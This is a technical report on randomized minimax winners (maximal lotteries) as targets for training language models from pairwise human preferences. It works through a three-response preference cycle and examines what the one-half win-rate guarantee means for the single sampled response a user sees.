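# What a randomized minimax winner guarantees to a user who sees one sampled response

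## Preference cycles and the minimax winner

In social choice theory, the study of how a group turns individual preferences into one decision, a minimax winner is a lottery over the available options. An option drawn from this lottery wins, on average, at least half the votes in a head-to-head comparison with any rival. Voting theorists devised it for elections in which every candidate loses to some other candidate. Researchers who train language models have since adopted it because the people who compare a model's responses can disagree in the same way as those voters.

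Developers collect these judgments as pairwise feedback. A person reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train the model towards the responses people pick. The model is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The user receives one response sampled from those probabilities.

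For a fixed prompt, the *population preference* P(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer response y to response y′, with a tie counting as one half. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret this share as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one, so if P(A ≻ B) is 0.65, then P(B ≻ A) is 0.35. The population preference does not measure how much better anyone finds the response they prefer.

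### How consistent people produce a cycle

In this example, one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the population has three user types. A user type is a group of people who rank the responses the same way.

| User type | Share | Ranking, best first | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 40% | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Type 2 | 35% | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
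| Type 3 | 25% | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Population preference | | | 65% | 75% | 60% |

Each person in this population has a consistent ranking from best to worst, but the majority preferences form a cycle: 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who analysed it. There is no *Condorcet winner*, which is a response that a majority prefers to each other response. Whichever response a developer picks, most users would prefer a particular other one.

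The cycle arises because a different coalition forms each majority. Types 1 and 3 put A over B, types 1 and 2 put B over C, and types 2 and 3 put C over A. No one belongs to all three coalitions, since no single ranking can agree with all three statements. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about users of a search engine: each user's preferences may be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) while the population's are not. The example does not depend on individuals holding circular preferences, though psychologists have long argued over whether they do. How often real populations produce cycles is a separate empirical question.

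### Why a single score cannot express the cycle

Standard RLHF does not work with population preferences directly. It first fits a reward model, which assigns each response y a single number r(y), and then trains the policy to collect as much reward as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the response with the higher score always gets more than one half. To reproduce the three majorities, the scores would have to satisfy:

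r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), hence r(A) > r(C);
but also r(C) > r(A).

No three reward values can match a cycle of preferences among three responses. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) make this argument with their own example of a cycle in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It holds for any reward function, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of training data.

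Fitting a reward model to such data still produces scores, of course. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, build on a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues to describe which ones: Bradley–Terry training ranks responses as the Borda count does, an old voting rule that orders candidates by their average success against all the others. If annotators compare each pair in the example equally often, B comes top with an average of 55%, ahead of A with 52.5% and C with 42.5%. So the reward model puts B first, although 65% of the population prefer A to B. (The proviso about equal comparisons matters. Munos and colleagues show that a reward model's scores depend on which responses the annotators happened to see.)

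The best-fitting scores imply that 48% prefer A to B, 58% prefer B to C and 43% prefer C to A. The true figures are 65%, 75% and 60%, so the fit is about 17 points too low on every pair. This shared error comes from the cycle, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.

Policy training then makes matters worse, because a policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the response with the highest score, even if the lead is tiny. In the example it would always give B. Swamy and colleagues found this in an experiment with circular preferences assembled from several sub-populations, where the method with a reward model converged to a deterministic policy every time. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which keeps some variety in the responses. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that this variety comes from the pretrained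 model, which was not trained on these people's preferences.

### Defining and computing the minimax winner

If no single response will do, the alternative is to randomise. A minimax winner is a policy p whose probabilities satisfy

Σ p(y) P(y ≻ y′) ≥ 1/2 for every response y′,

where the sum runs over all responses y. The left-hand side is the policy's *win rate* against y′, the average population preference over the random draw. The *competitor* y′ may be any response at all, and it makes no difference if the competitor randomises as well: its result is then an average over single responses, each of which the policy already ties or beats.

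Munos and colleagues reach the same object through a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, and a player's payoff is the win rate of their policy over the other's. Both want the policy with the highest worst-case win rate, which is the policy π that attains max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′). Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 ensures that such a policy exists, and its worst-case win rate is exactly one half because the two players face identical choices. When a Condorcet winner exists, the minimax winner gives it probability 1.

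For the example it helps to work with margins, that is, the share who prefer one response minus the share who prefer the other. A leads B by 65 − 35 = 30 points, B leads C by 50, and C leads A by 20. A win rate of at least one half is the same thing as an average margin of at least zero. Write a, b and c for the probabilities of the three responses. The conditions are then:

- against competitor A: 0.20c − 0.30b ≥ 0, so c ≥ 1.5b
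- against competitor B: 0.30a − 0.50c ≥ 0, so a ≥ (5/3)c
- against competitor C: 0.50b − 0.20a ≥ 0, so 2.5b ≥ a

Chaining the three conditions gives a ≥ (5/3)c ≥ 2.5b ≥ a. Because the chain begins and ends with a, every inequality must be an equality, so a = 2.5b and c = 1.5b. The probabilities sum to one, so the minimax winner draws A with probability a = 0.5, B with probability b = 0.2 and C with probability c = 0.3. No other policy meets all three conditions.

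In any cycle of three responses, the minimax winner gives each response a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 0.5 because B leads C by 50 points, B gets 0.2 because C leads A by 20, and C gets 0.3 because A leads B by 30. B's lead over C is the largest of the three, so a competitor who always offers B does very well whenever the policy draws C. Only A beats B, so the policy must draw A often to offset this.

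These weights do not measure popularity. B gets the smallest probability, even though it is the favourite of 35% of users and the response that a reward model would rank highest. A policy that drew each type's favourite in proportion to the type's size would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) uses it as its main point of comparison. Random dictatorship is not a minimax winner, although it sounds fairer, because it wins only 47.25% of its comparisons against a competitor who always gives A.

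Munos and colleagues count it as an advantage that the minimax winner's probabilities are stable when the make-up of the population changes slightly. They describe three groups of people, each with a firm preference on only one pair of responses and none on the other two pairs. If one group's share rises from 32% to 35% while the other two stay equal in size, a reward-trained policy switches from always giving one response to always giving a different one, while the minimax winner's probabilities move by at most three percentage points. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, apply the concept to ranking whole models instead of single responses, and stress that small shifts in the mix of users can change the probabilities sharply. Both claims are right, since the probabilities change continuously but can change fast. In the running example,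 every percentage point of the population that switches from type 1 to type 2 adds two percentage points to B's probability and takes two from C's.

### Names and history

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965. Fishburn (1984) arrived at it independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* and developed it as a voting procedure that builds a lottery from the ballots and draws the winner from it. Brandl and colleagues point out that Kreweras considered only who wins each pairwise vote, while Fishburn's definition allows margins to be counted or ignored. Under Kreweras's version, each of the three responses in the example would get probability one third, and that policy wins only 46.7% of its comparisons against B. The calculation above and the work on language models both use the full margins.

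Economists, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered the lottery several times. Brandl and colleagues gave one reason for this by proving that, under mild background conditions, it is the only randomised voting rule that satisfies two consistency requirements. First, if two electorates would each choose the same lottery, their union must choose it too. Second, if one option comes in several near-identical versions, the other options keep their probabilities, and the versions divide the option's own probability as the rule would if they were the only options on the ballot. The second requirement is useful for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

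Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, recommended the lottery for actual elections and considered it the most natural way to resolve a Condorcet cycle. Their comparison of voting systems also includes a different rule called "minimax", which is deterministic and elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. In the example, it would pick A every time, since A's only defeat is by 20 points. A reader who looks up "minimax" in the voting literature will probably find this rule first.

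The concept entered machine learning through the dueling bandits problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best. For example, a search engine might mix two rankings of web pages and record which links people click. Earlier work had mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík and colleagues dropped this assumption and aimed for what they called a von Neumann winner, which always exists. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) used the same target in the theory of RLHF for preferences that no reward function can represent.

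Two papers then turned the minimax winner into training methods. Munos and colleagues first train a model to predict P(y ≻ y′) for any pair of responses. They then sample one response from the current policy and one from a blend of the current and original policies, and use the predicted preference between the two as the reward. They call this Nash learning from human feedback and tested it on text summarisation. Swamy and colleagues use a simpler method. Their policy produces several outputs, a preference model compares them with one another, and each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They proved that the average of the policies produced during training approaches a minimax winner, so training one policy against itself is enough. Their experiments were on simulated control tasks, not on text. In practice, both methods approximate a minimax winner. The algorithm of Munos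 and colleagues, for instance, converges to a version of the equilibrium that includes a penalty for diverging from the original model.

The literature has several names for the same concept. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, bandit researchers call it a von Neumann winner, and language model researchers often call it the Nash equilibrium of the preference model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning and its variants aim at the maximal lottery. From here on, this report uses Swamy and colleagues' term, "minimax winner", for all of these.

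This line of work is still active. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) list eight training methods that followed Nash learning within about two years, and add their own. They split the preference between two responses into a difference of ordinary scores and a separate term that can be cyclic. Training starts with the scores and gradually adds the cyclic term, and it again ends at the equilibrium of the full preference game.

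## The one-half guarantee and what it averages over

The guarantee of a minimax winner is easiest to state for two policies, p and q. Write W(p, q) for the win rate of p against q:

W(p, q) = Σ p(y) q(y′) P(y ≻ y′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a response y and a response y′. In this notation, a minimax winner p satisfies

W(p, q) ≥ 1/2 for every competitor q.

The guarantee has the form "there is a policy p such that, for every competitor q, ...". The reverse order would make it trivial, because a developer who already knows the competitor can copy it and tie. A minimax winner is a single distribution, fixed before anyone names a competitor, that at least ties with every competitor.

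### Why such a policy always exists

The proof is short. Because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one (a property called antisymmetry), W(p, q) and W(q, p) do too, so any policy scores exactly 1/2 against itself. Now suppose the developer knew q and could choose p in reply. Copying q scores 1/2, so the best reply scores at least that much:

min over q of max over p of W(p, q) ≥ 1/2.

In this version the developer moves second, which ought to be an advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem removes it. When there are finitely many responses and both sides may randomise, moving first is as good as moving second:

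max over p of min over q of W(p, q) = min over q of max over p of W(p, q) ≥ 1/2.

Any policy that attains the maximum on the left is a minimax winner. No policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because the competitor can copy the policy. Dudík and colleagues give essentially the same proof with margins in place of shares. Language models meet the finiteness condition as long as responses have a maximum length, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume.

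The theorem would fail without randomisation. If both sides in the running example had to commit to a single response, a developer who moved first would do best with A, and would get 40% against C. The developer would get at least 60% by moving second, because every response loses to some other response by 60 to 40 or worse. When both sides can randomise, both figures become 50%.

The minimax winner of the example draws A, B and C with probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Its win rates are:

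- against A: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.50
- against B: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.50
- against C: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.50

All three win rates must be exactly one half. The policy scores 1/2 against itself, and that score is a weighted average of its win rates against A, B and C. None of the three is below 1/2, so none can be above it. The same is true for every response in the *support* of a minimax winner, meaning every response to which it gives positive probability. A minimax winner can do better than a tie only against responses it never gives. If the example had a fourth response D that everyone ranked last, the policy would win 100% of its comparisons with D.

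### What the half is an average over

Munos and colleagues define the preference for one policy over another as an average over a random prompt, a response drawn from each policy, and a randomly chosen person who picks the better response. If all of these are drawn afresh for each of many comparisons, the minimax winner wins at least half the time.

In their own evaluation, the most successful version of their algorithm won at least 53% of its comparisons with each of the other 13 models tested. They estimated each win rate from 2,000 samples of prompts and responses, using the language model PaLM 2 Large in place of the person. That is a good result, but the guarantee covers every possible competitor, and an experiment can test only models that have been trained.

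Who counts as a randomly chosen person depends on the data. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) define the population preference over a target population of annotators. They note that a learned preference model has to generalise from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users, and from curated prompts to unseen ones. If the users differ from the annotators, the one-half guarantee applies to the annotators.

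The prompt is easy to overlook because many papers drop it from the notation. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) averages over prompts from a fixed distribution but often leaves them out to keep the formulas short. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) assumes there is only one prompt. The guarantee W(p, q) ≥ 1/2 looks the same in both cases. A policy that can choose a separate distribution for each prompt can meet the guarantee on every prompt, while a policy from a restricted class may meet it only on average. The running example has a single prompt, so its 50% averages only over the two draws and the person.

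Economists call this an *ex ante* guarantee, meaning that it holds on average, before anyone has drawn a response. The competitor may know the distribution. If a developer published the model's weights, a competitor could work out the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, but A, B and C would each still score 50% against them. The competitor must not know the draw, since one who knew it was A could answer with C and win 60% of the time. The formula for W(p, q) includes this condition by using the product p(y) q(y′), which is the probability of two independent draws. The choice of the person must also be independent of both draws.

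### Expected share and majority win

In the guarantee, "wins at least half of its comparisons" refers to the *expected share*, which is the share of people who prefer the policy's response to the competitor's, averaged over the draws. The phrase could also refer to the chance of a *majority win*, which is the probability that the policy draws a response that most people prefer to the competitor's, but the guarantee does not cover this.

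Suppose the competitor is C. The policy draws A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.3. A loses the vote, since only 40% of people prefer it to C, while B wins and C ties with itself. If a tie counts as half a win, the chance of a majority win is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. The expected share is still 50% because, unlike a count of majorities, it takes the size of each victory into account, and A loses to C by only 20 points while B beats C by 50.

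By contrast, a policy that gives each response probability one third always has a 50% chance of a majority win, counting a tie as half a win, because against any competitor one of its three responses wins the vote, one loses and one ties. However, its expected share can fall below one half.

| Competitor | Minimax winner: expected share | Minimax winner: chance of a majority win | One third each: expected share | One third each: chance of a majority win |
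|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 48.3% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 46.7% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 35% | 55% | 50% |

The field's vocabulary makes the confusion easy, because "beats" can describe either one person's choice or a majority vote. Dudík and colleagues call a single comparison with a random outcome a "duel", and they write of the probability that one option beats another in a duel. A few lines later they define "a beats b" to mean that a wins duels with b more than half the time, which in a population of users means that a majority prefers a.

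Voting theorists call Kreweras's version, which ignores the margins and so gives one third each, a C1 maximal lottery. They call the minimax winner, which uses the margins, a C2 maximal lottery.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, complain that the literature often ignores the difference between C1 and C2 lotteries. They describe the C2 guarantee in terms of the expected number of voters on each side, which is equivalent to the expected share. In their example, five voters form a cycle with margins of one, three and one votes. The C1 lottery gives each option one third, while the C2 lottery gives one option three fifths and the other two one fifth each. They also cite an election in which the two lotteries have no option in common.

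They also prove that, among all maximal lotteries, only the C2 kind is always Pareto efficient, meaning that no other lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none. Their counterexample to C1 has nine options and five voters, and its pairwise majorities are so symmetrical that the C1 lottery gives every option a probability of one ninth. Yet each voter ranks three of the options directly below three others, and moving all the probability from the lower three to the upper three improves the lottery for all five voters. C1 can be inefficient in this way because it uses only the winners of the pairwise votes, although needing less information is a practical advantage.

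For a chatbot, the expected share usually matters more. Each response goes to one person, and the expected share is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to the competitor's. The chance of a majority win would matter to, say, a committee that draws one official answer and must then defend it in a vote.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a training method could end up with either lottery, depending on how the payoff in the preference game is computed from the population preference. Using the population preference itself as the payoff gives the usual minimax winner, while a step function that equals 1 for any majority and 0 for any minority gives the C1 lottery. A developer could switch from the first payoff to the second without noticing. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce each comparison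 to a single label by majority vote before training. A preference model trained on such labels would record A's 65% over B as 100%, and Nash learning would then aim for the lottery that gives each response a one-third chance.

### How the papers describe it

The informal descriptions in the main papers are stronger than their formulas. In their abstract, Munos and colleagues describe a policy that "consistently" generates responses preferred to those of any competing policy. Their formal definition requires only a win rate of at least 1/2, so a tie is enough. "On average" would have been accurate, because in the example the policy gives A half the time, and in those cases 60% of people would have preferred C.

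A minimax winner can give a large minority of people the response they like less every time. Suppose there are only two responses, and 60% of people prefer the first. That response is a Condorcet winner, so the minimax winner always gives it, and the other 40% never get the response they prefer. The guarantee therefore doesn't support the claim by Swamy and colleagues that a minimax winner, though it cannot always make everyone happy, never makes "a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy". The guarantee also doesn't require a mixture of responses when the population is evenly split, because every policy is then a minimax winner, including one that always serves the same half. Yet their introduction uses an even split to argue against reward models, on the grounds that a tiny error in the scores can lead a policy to serve one half of the population and ignore the other.

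Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as an attempt to maximise the probability of picking an option that would win a majority comparison against any other option. Taken literally, this means picking a Condorcet winner, which has zero probability under every policy when there is a cycle. If the competitor is fixed first, the description fits the C1 lottery, whose chance of a majority win in the example is at least 50% against every competitor, while the C2 lottery's chance falls as low as 35%. Their equations use margins and define the C2 lottery, so their theorems are unaffected.

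More recent papers tend to state the guarantee more carefully. Khalaf and colleagues write that no model and no mixture of models can beat the lottery "in expectation". *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives a win rate of one half against any other policy, which is also correct if one half is read as a minimum.

### Approximate winners and estimated preferences

Training never reaches an exact minimax winner. Dudík and colleagues call a policy ε-approximate if its average margin against every competitor is at least −ε. Margins run from −1 to 1 and win rates from 0 to 1, so a shortfall of ε in the margin equals ε/2 in the win rate. An ε-approximate policy therefore wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of its comparisons, or 45% when ε = 0.1.

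The algorithm of Swamy and colleagues has a bound of this type. For a one-step choice among n responses, ε is at most 8√(log n / T) after T rounds of training. With three responses, about 7,000 rounds are enough to bring ε down to 0.1. The bound applies to the average of all the policies from those rounds, but the practical version of the algorithm keeps only the single policy that did best on validation data. This matters because, when preferences are cyclic, successive policies can keep circling the minimax winner while their average approaches it.

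Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm so that the latest policy converges without averaging. They prove that after T steps its KL divergence from the target is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. KL divergence is the average log ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses. For the values used in their experiments, τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 12.5, which is too large to imply anything about win rates. The experiments also used a gradient-based variant that the theorem does not cover.

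Errors in the preference model also weaken the guarantee. If the model is off by at most δ on every pair of responses, an exact minimax winner for the model still wins at least 1/2 − δ of its comparisons when real people judge them. Shi and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner remains the winner under much larger errors, as long as the model gets the direction of every majority right. In a cycle, even errors that preserve those directions can change the policy's probabilities, which depend on the sizes of the majorities.

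Ties are a minor source of error. Annotators often have to pick one of two responses even if they like both equally. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this does no harm if indifferent annotators choose at random. They recommend shuffling the order of the responses, because annotators who tend to choose whichever comes first would distort the figures.

### The effect of a KL penalty

The penalty for moving away from the original model also changes the game itself: each side now loses τ times its own KL divergence from the original model μ. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy p scores at least 1/2 in the penalised game, and moving the penalties to the other side gives its ordinary win rate:

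W(p, q) ≥ 1/2 + τ [KL(p, μ) − KL(q, μ)].

The one-half guarantee still holds against a competitor that stays at least as close to the original model as p does, but a competitor that moves further away can win more than half the time. Suppose the original model in the running example gives each response probability one third, and τ is 0.1. The equilibrium policy then draws A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, and wins 47.5% of its comparisons with a competitor that always gives A.

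When responses are long, even a small τ can weaken the guarantee a lot. Suppose a competitor always gives the same 50-word answer, and the original model gives each word a probability of about 37%. The competitor's KL divergence is then 50. At τ = 0.008 this lowers the guaranteed win rate by 0.4, so if p is close to the original model, the formula guarantees little more than 10%. The true win rate may well be higher, since this is only a lower bound.

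### Sampling the model as trained

The guarantee applies to a specific probability distribution, so it only holds if the deployed model samples from that distribution. Many applications change the distribution when they generate text. The extreme case is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). If this produces the most likely response, the policy in the example always gives A, and its win rate against C drops from 50% to 40%.

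Greedy decoding can do worse than that, because it may not find the most likely response. Suppose the model can phrase A in two ways that begin with different words, each with probability 0.25, while B still has probability 0.2 and C has 0.3. C now has the most likely first word, so greedy decoding always gives C, which wins 25% of its comparisons with B. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) proves more generally that, for responses of any even length, there are models whose greedy output is exponentially less probable than another text. (The equilibrium in its title is between the words of one text and is unrelated to the preference game.) In one of the paper's examples, two replacements made a greedy text 1.7 times as probable.

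Lowering the temperature is a milder change. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature of 1/2 squares the probabilities before rescaling. If each response in the example is a single token, the probabilities become 0.658, 0.105 and 0.237, and the win rate against C is 46%. At T = 2, the policy draws B and C more often, and its win rate against B is 48%. Top-p sampling, also common, discards the least likely options. With a threshold of 0.8, it would drop B, leaving a win rate of 44% against C. Since the minimax winner in the example is unique, any change to its probabilities lowers its win rate against some competitor below 50%.

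For longer responses the effect is harder to calculate, because the temperature acts on each token separately. Squaring and rescaling the token probabilities at each step gives a different distribution from squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole responses. Munos and colleagues ran into a similar problem in training. Their algorithm calls for a blend of two policies over whole responses, but that was impractical to compute, so they blended the policies one token at a time. They note that the results differ and leave the analysis to future work.

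*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. With greedy decoding, which prevents a model from randomising, the three larger models fell into a fixed alternation in which the same player won every round. These models were not trained as minimax winners, but the loss has the same cause. An opponent whose choices happen to fit a deterministic player's pattern can beat that player every time.

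Some evidence suggests that decoding settings matter little for aligned models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compared settings from nearly greedy to high temperature on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Aligned models' scores typically varied by less than 10%, against up to 31% for models without alignment training. The paper attributes this to aligned models having few plausible continuations to choose from. But those questions have correct answers, whereas a minimax winner for a cycle must randomize among several responses, which makes it much more sensitive to these settings.

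## After the draw: what holds for the one response a user sees

Each user gets one response, even from a model that samples from exactly the right distribution. Suppose the policy in the running example, which samples with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, draws A. The user then has a response that 60% of people would trade for C. The one-half guarantee allows this because it holds ex ante, on average over the possible draws. An *ex post guarantee* holds for whichever response the policy has drawn.

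The one-half guarantee would hold ex post only if P(y ≻ y′) ≥ 1/2 for every response y in the support and every competitor y′. Each response in the example loses to another, so no policy can meet this condition. The guarantee does hold ex post when there is a Condorcet winner, because the minimax winner then always draws that response. Khalaf and colleagues found such a case when they computed the lottery over whole models from votes on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' responses. The lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

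In a cycle, some weaker statements do hold ex post.

### What holds for every response the policy can draw

Each response in a minimax winner's support wins, on average, exactly half of its comparisons with fresh draws from the same policy, as A, B and C did.

After the policy has drawn A, no other response would do better against a second draw, because no response wins more than half of its comparisons with a minimax winner. This guarantee holds ex post, but it averages over the second draw and over the person judging, and it applies only when the opponent is the policy itself.

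A response in the support also belongs to the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it, meaning that a majority prefers them. Suppose p gave some of its probability to responses outside the Smith set. Let q be a policy that samples from p but draws again whenever the result falls outside the set. When p's response is inside the set, q ties with it on average because both responses come from the same distribution. When p's response is outside the set, q's response beats it. So q would win more than half of its comparisons with p, which is impossible. (If p gave all its probability to responses outside the set, any member of the set would beat it.) Rivest and Shen credit Fishburn with the original proof for elections.

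This proof relies on the facts that two draws from the same distribution tie on average and that a majority counts for more than a tie. Shi and colleagues proved that a training method needs exactly these two properties if it replaces each population preference t with a payoff Ψ(t) that is continuous at 1/2. That is, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) must equal 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) must be less than Ψ(1/2) whenever t is below 1/2. They assume that no two responses tie exactly, which is always true with an odd number of annotators. The ordinary minimax winner's payoff, Ψ(t) = t, and the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), both satisfy these conditions, although they lead to different probabilities.

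The main weakness is that a learned preference model's estimates of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) may not add up to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this. A policy trained on such a model could give responses from outside the Smith set.

Membership in the Smith set can be weak evidence that a response is good, because the set can include a response that everyone ranks below another. In the running example, all three responses are in the set. Suppose we add a response D that everyone ranks directly below C. D is also in the set, because 60% of people prefer D to A, and the set must include any response that beats one of its members.

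Pareto efficiency does exclude D. A response is Pareto optimal if no other response is better for some people and worse for none. The tie property explains why a minimax winner draws only Pareto optimal responses. If D were in the support, it would win half of its comparisons with the policy. C does at least as well as D against every response, since anyone who prefers D to something also prefers C to it, and C beats D. C would therefore win more than half of its comparisons with the policy, which no response can do against a minimax winner.

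Economists distinguish two kinds of efficiency for lotteries, both defined in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022). A lottery is ex post efficient if every outcome it can draw is Pareto optimal. It is ex ante efficient if no other lottery is better for some people and worse for none. A lottery is better for a person if it gives them at least as high a chance of getting one of their top k options for every k, and a higher chance for some k. Ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency, but not the other way round.

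Their example has three people and six options that form two interlaced cycles. One lottery gives each person an equal chance of their first, third or fifth choice, and the other gives each an equal chance of their second, fourth or sixth. All three people are better off with the first lottery. But every option is Pareto optimal, so someone who inspected only the option drawn would find nothing wrong with the second.

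In their comparison of maximal lotteries, Brandl and colleagues proved that the minimax winner is always efficient in the stronger, ex ante sense. This is a reason to favour the policy but not a reason to randomise, because any lottery over part of an efficient lottery's support is also efficient, according to a result that Echenique and colleagues present. Always answering A, always answering B and always answering C are therefore all efficient too.

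### How large a majority can prefer another response

A majority of people prefer one specific other response to whichever response the policy has drawn.

| Response drawn | Probability | Win rate against a fresh draw | Response that beats it | Share who prefer that response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50% | C | 60% |
| B | 0.2 | 50% | A | 65% |
| C | 0.3 | 50% | B | 75% |

A competitor who sees the draw can answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. On average this competitor wins 0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 65% + 0.3 × 75% = 65.5% of comparisons.

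When there are three responses and each person ranks them consistently, the average cannot exceed two thirds. Each person agrees with at most two of the three majorities in the cycle, so the three shares sum to at most 200%. The average is highest when the three shares are equal.

With longer cycles, a larger majority can prefer another response to the one drawn. In one example, n responses are arranged in a circle and there are n equally large user types, each of which starts its ranking at a different response and then follows the circle round. Only one type prefers a given response to the one just before it in the circle. Drawing each response with probability 1/n is a minimax winner by symmetry, and whichever response is drawn, a share (n − 1)/n of users prefer the one before it. That share is 90% with ten responses and 99% with a hundred. It can get as close to 100% as one likes, but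 Pareto efficiency rules out a unanimous preference for another response.

The policy can include a response that a large majority opposes and still draw it only rarely. Brandl and colleagues give an example that uses the same three rankings as the running example in different proportions: 48% of people rank A, B, C, 3% rank B, C, A, and 49% rank C, A, B. They remark that no reasonable deterministic rule would pick B, since 97% prefer A to it. The minimax winner still draws B 4% of the time. It draws C 94% of the time, and C loses to B by only 51 to 49. A competitor who sees the draw wins 52.9% on average. Unlike in the circle of ten, where every draw is equally bad, the very unpopular draw in this population is rare.

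### Committing first and answering second

A developer who worries about a competitor answering second should not randomise. Against such a competitor, each response gets its worst-case share: 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. A policy that mixes them gets a weighted average of these figures, which cannot exceed 40%. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) make the same point in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* about their training method, in which a second policy sees the first one's response before it replies. They also object to randomised policies because some applications need consistent answers.

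If a competitor answers second, the best choice is the response whose worst defeat is smallest. Voting theorists call this the Simpson–Kramer rule, or "minimax", the name that Rivest and Shen use. In the running example, the rule always picks A, which loses at most 60% of comparisons.

Against a competitor who must commit without seeing the draw, the minimax winner has a worst-case win rate of 50%, compared with 40% for always answering A. If the competitor sees the draw, the minimax winner's worst case falls to 34.5%, while always answering A stays at 40% because the competitor already knows the response will be A. The minimax winner has the better worst case as long as the competitor sees the draw in less than about 65% of comparisons.

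The Simpson–Kramer rule has its own drawback, since it can pick a response from outside the Smith set. Suppose A, B and C form a symmetric cycle in which each loses to another by two to one. Add a response D that 49% of people rank first and 51% rank last, with the same split within each user type. D loses to all three, but only by 51 to 49, so its worst defeat is the smallest and the rule selects it, whereas the randomized minimax winner never does.

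Rivest and Shen compared the lottery with deterministic voting rules in 10,000 simulated elections, each with five candidates and 100 voters at random points on a sphere. Every voter ranked the candidates by distance. The deterministic "minimax" rule chose a candidate in the lottery's support, meaning one the lottery could choose, 99.15% of the time, against 55% for plurality voting and 73% for instant-runoff voting. Part of that agreement is automatic, because about 64% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, which minimax and the lottery always choose. In the remaining elections, minimax chose a candidate outside the support only about 2% of the time.

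Rivest and Shen also tried a deterministic version of the lottery, which always elects the candidate with the highest probability. In the running example, this version would also always give A. Because its choice is in the support, it ties with the lottery on average, and in the simulation it did slightly better than the lottery against every other rule tested. Against "minimax", its average lead was 0.14% of voters, while the lottery's was 0.02%. None of the other rules was designed to exploit the deterministic version. Randomising protects against a competitor who has worked out what the policy will do, and a developer who faces no such competitor may gain little from randomising.

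### From an expected win rate to a single response

Suppose a developer tells a user to be content with A because the policy that produced it wins at least half of its comparisons. The argument behind this has five premises:

1. A response is better for a person than an alternative if the person prefers it, and it does not matter by how much.
2. The draw, the alternative and the choice of the person are independent of one another.
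3. Under these conditions, the chance that a person prefers the minimax winner's response is at least one half whatever the alternative, and no policy can guarantee more.
4. Someone who faces an uncertain choice should go by the expected result, even if they face it only once.
5. A good reason to choose a policy is also a good reason to accept the response it draws.

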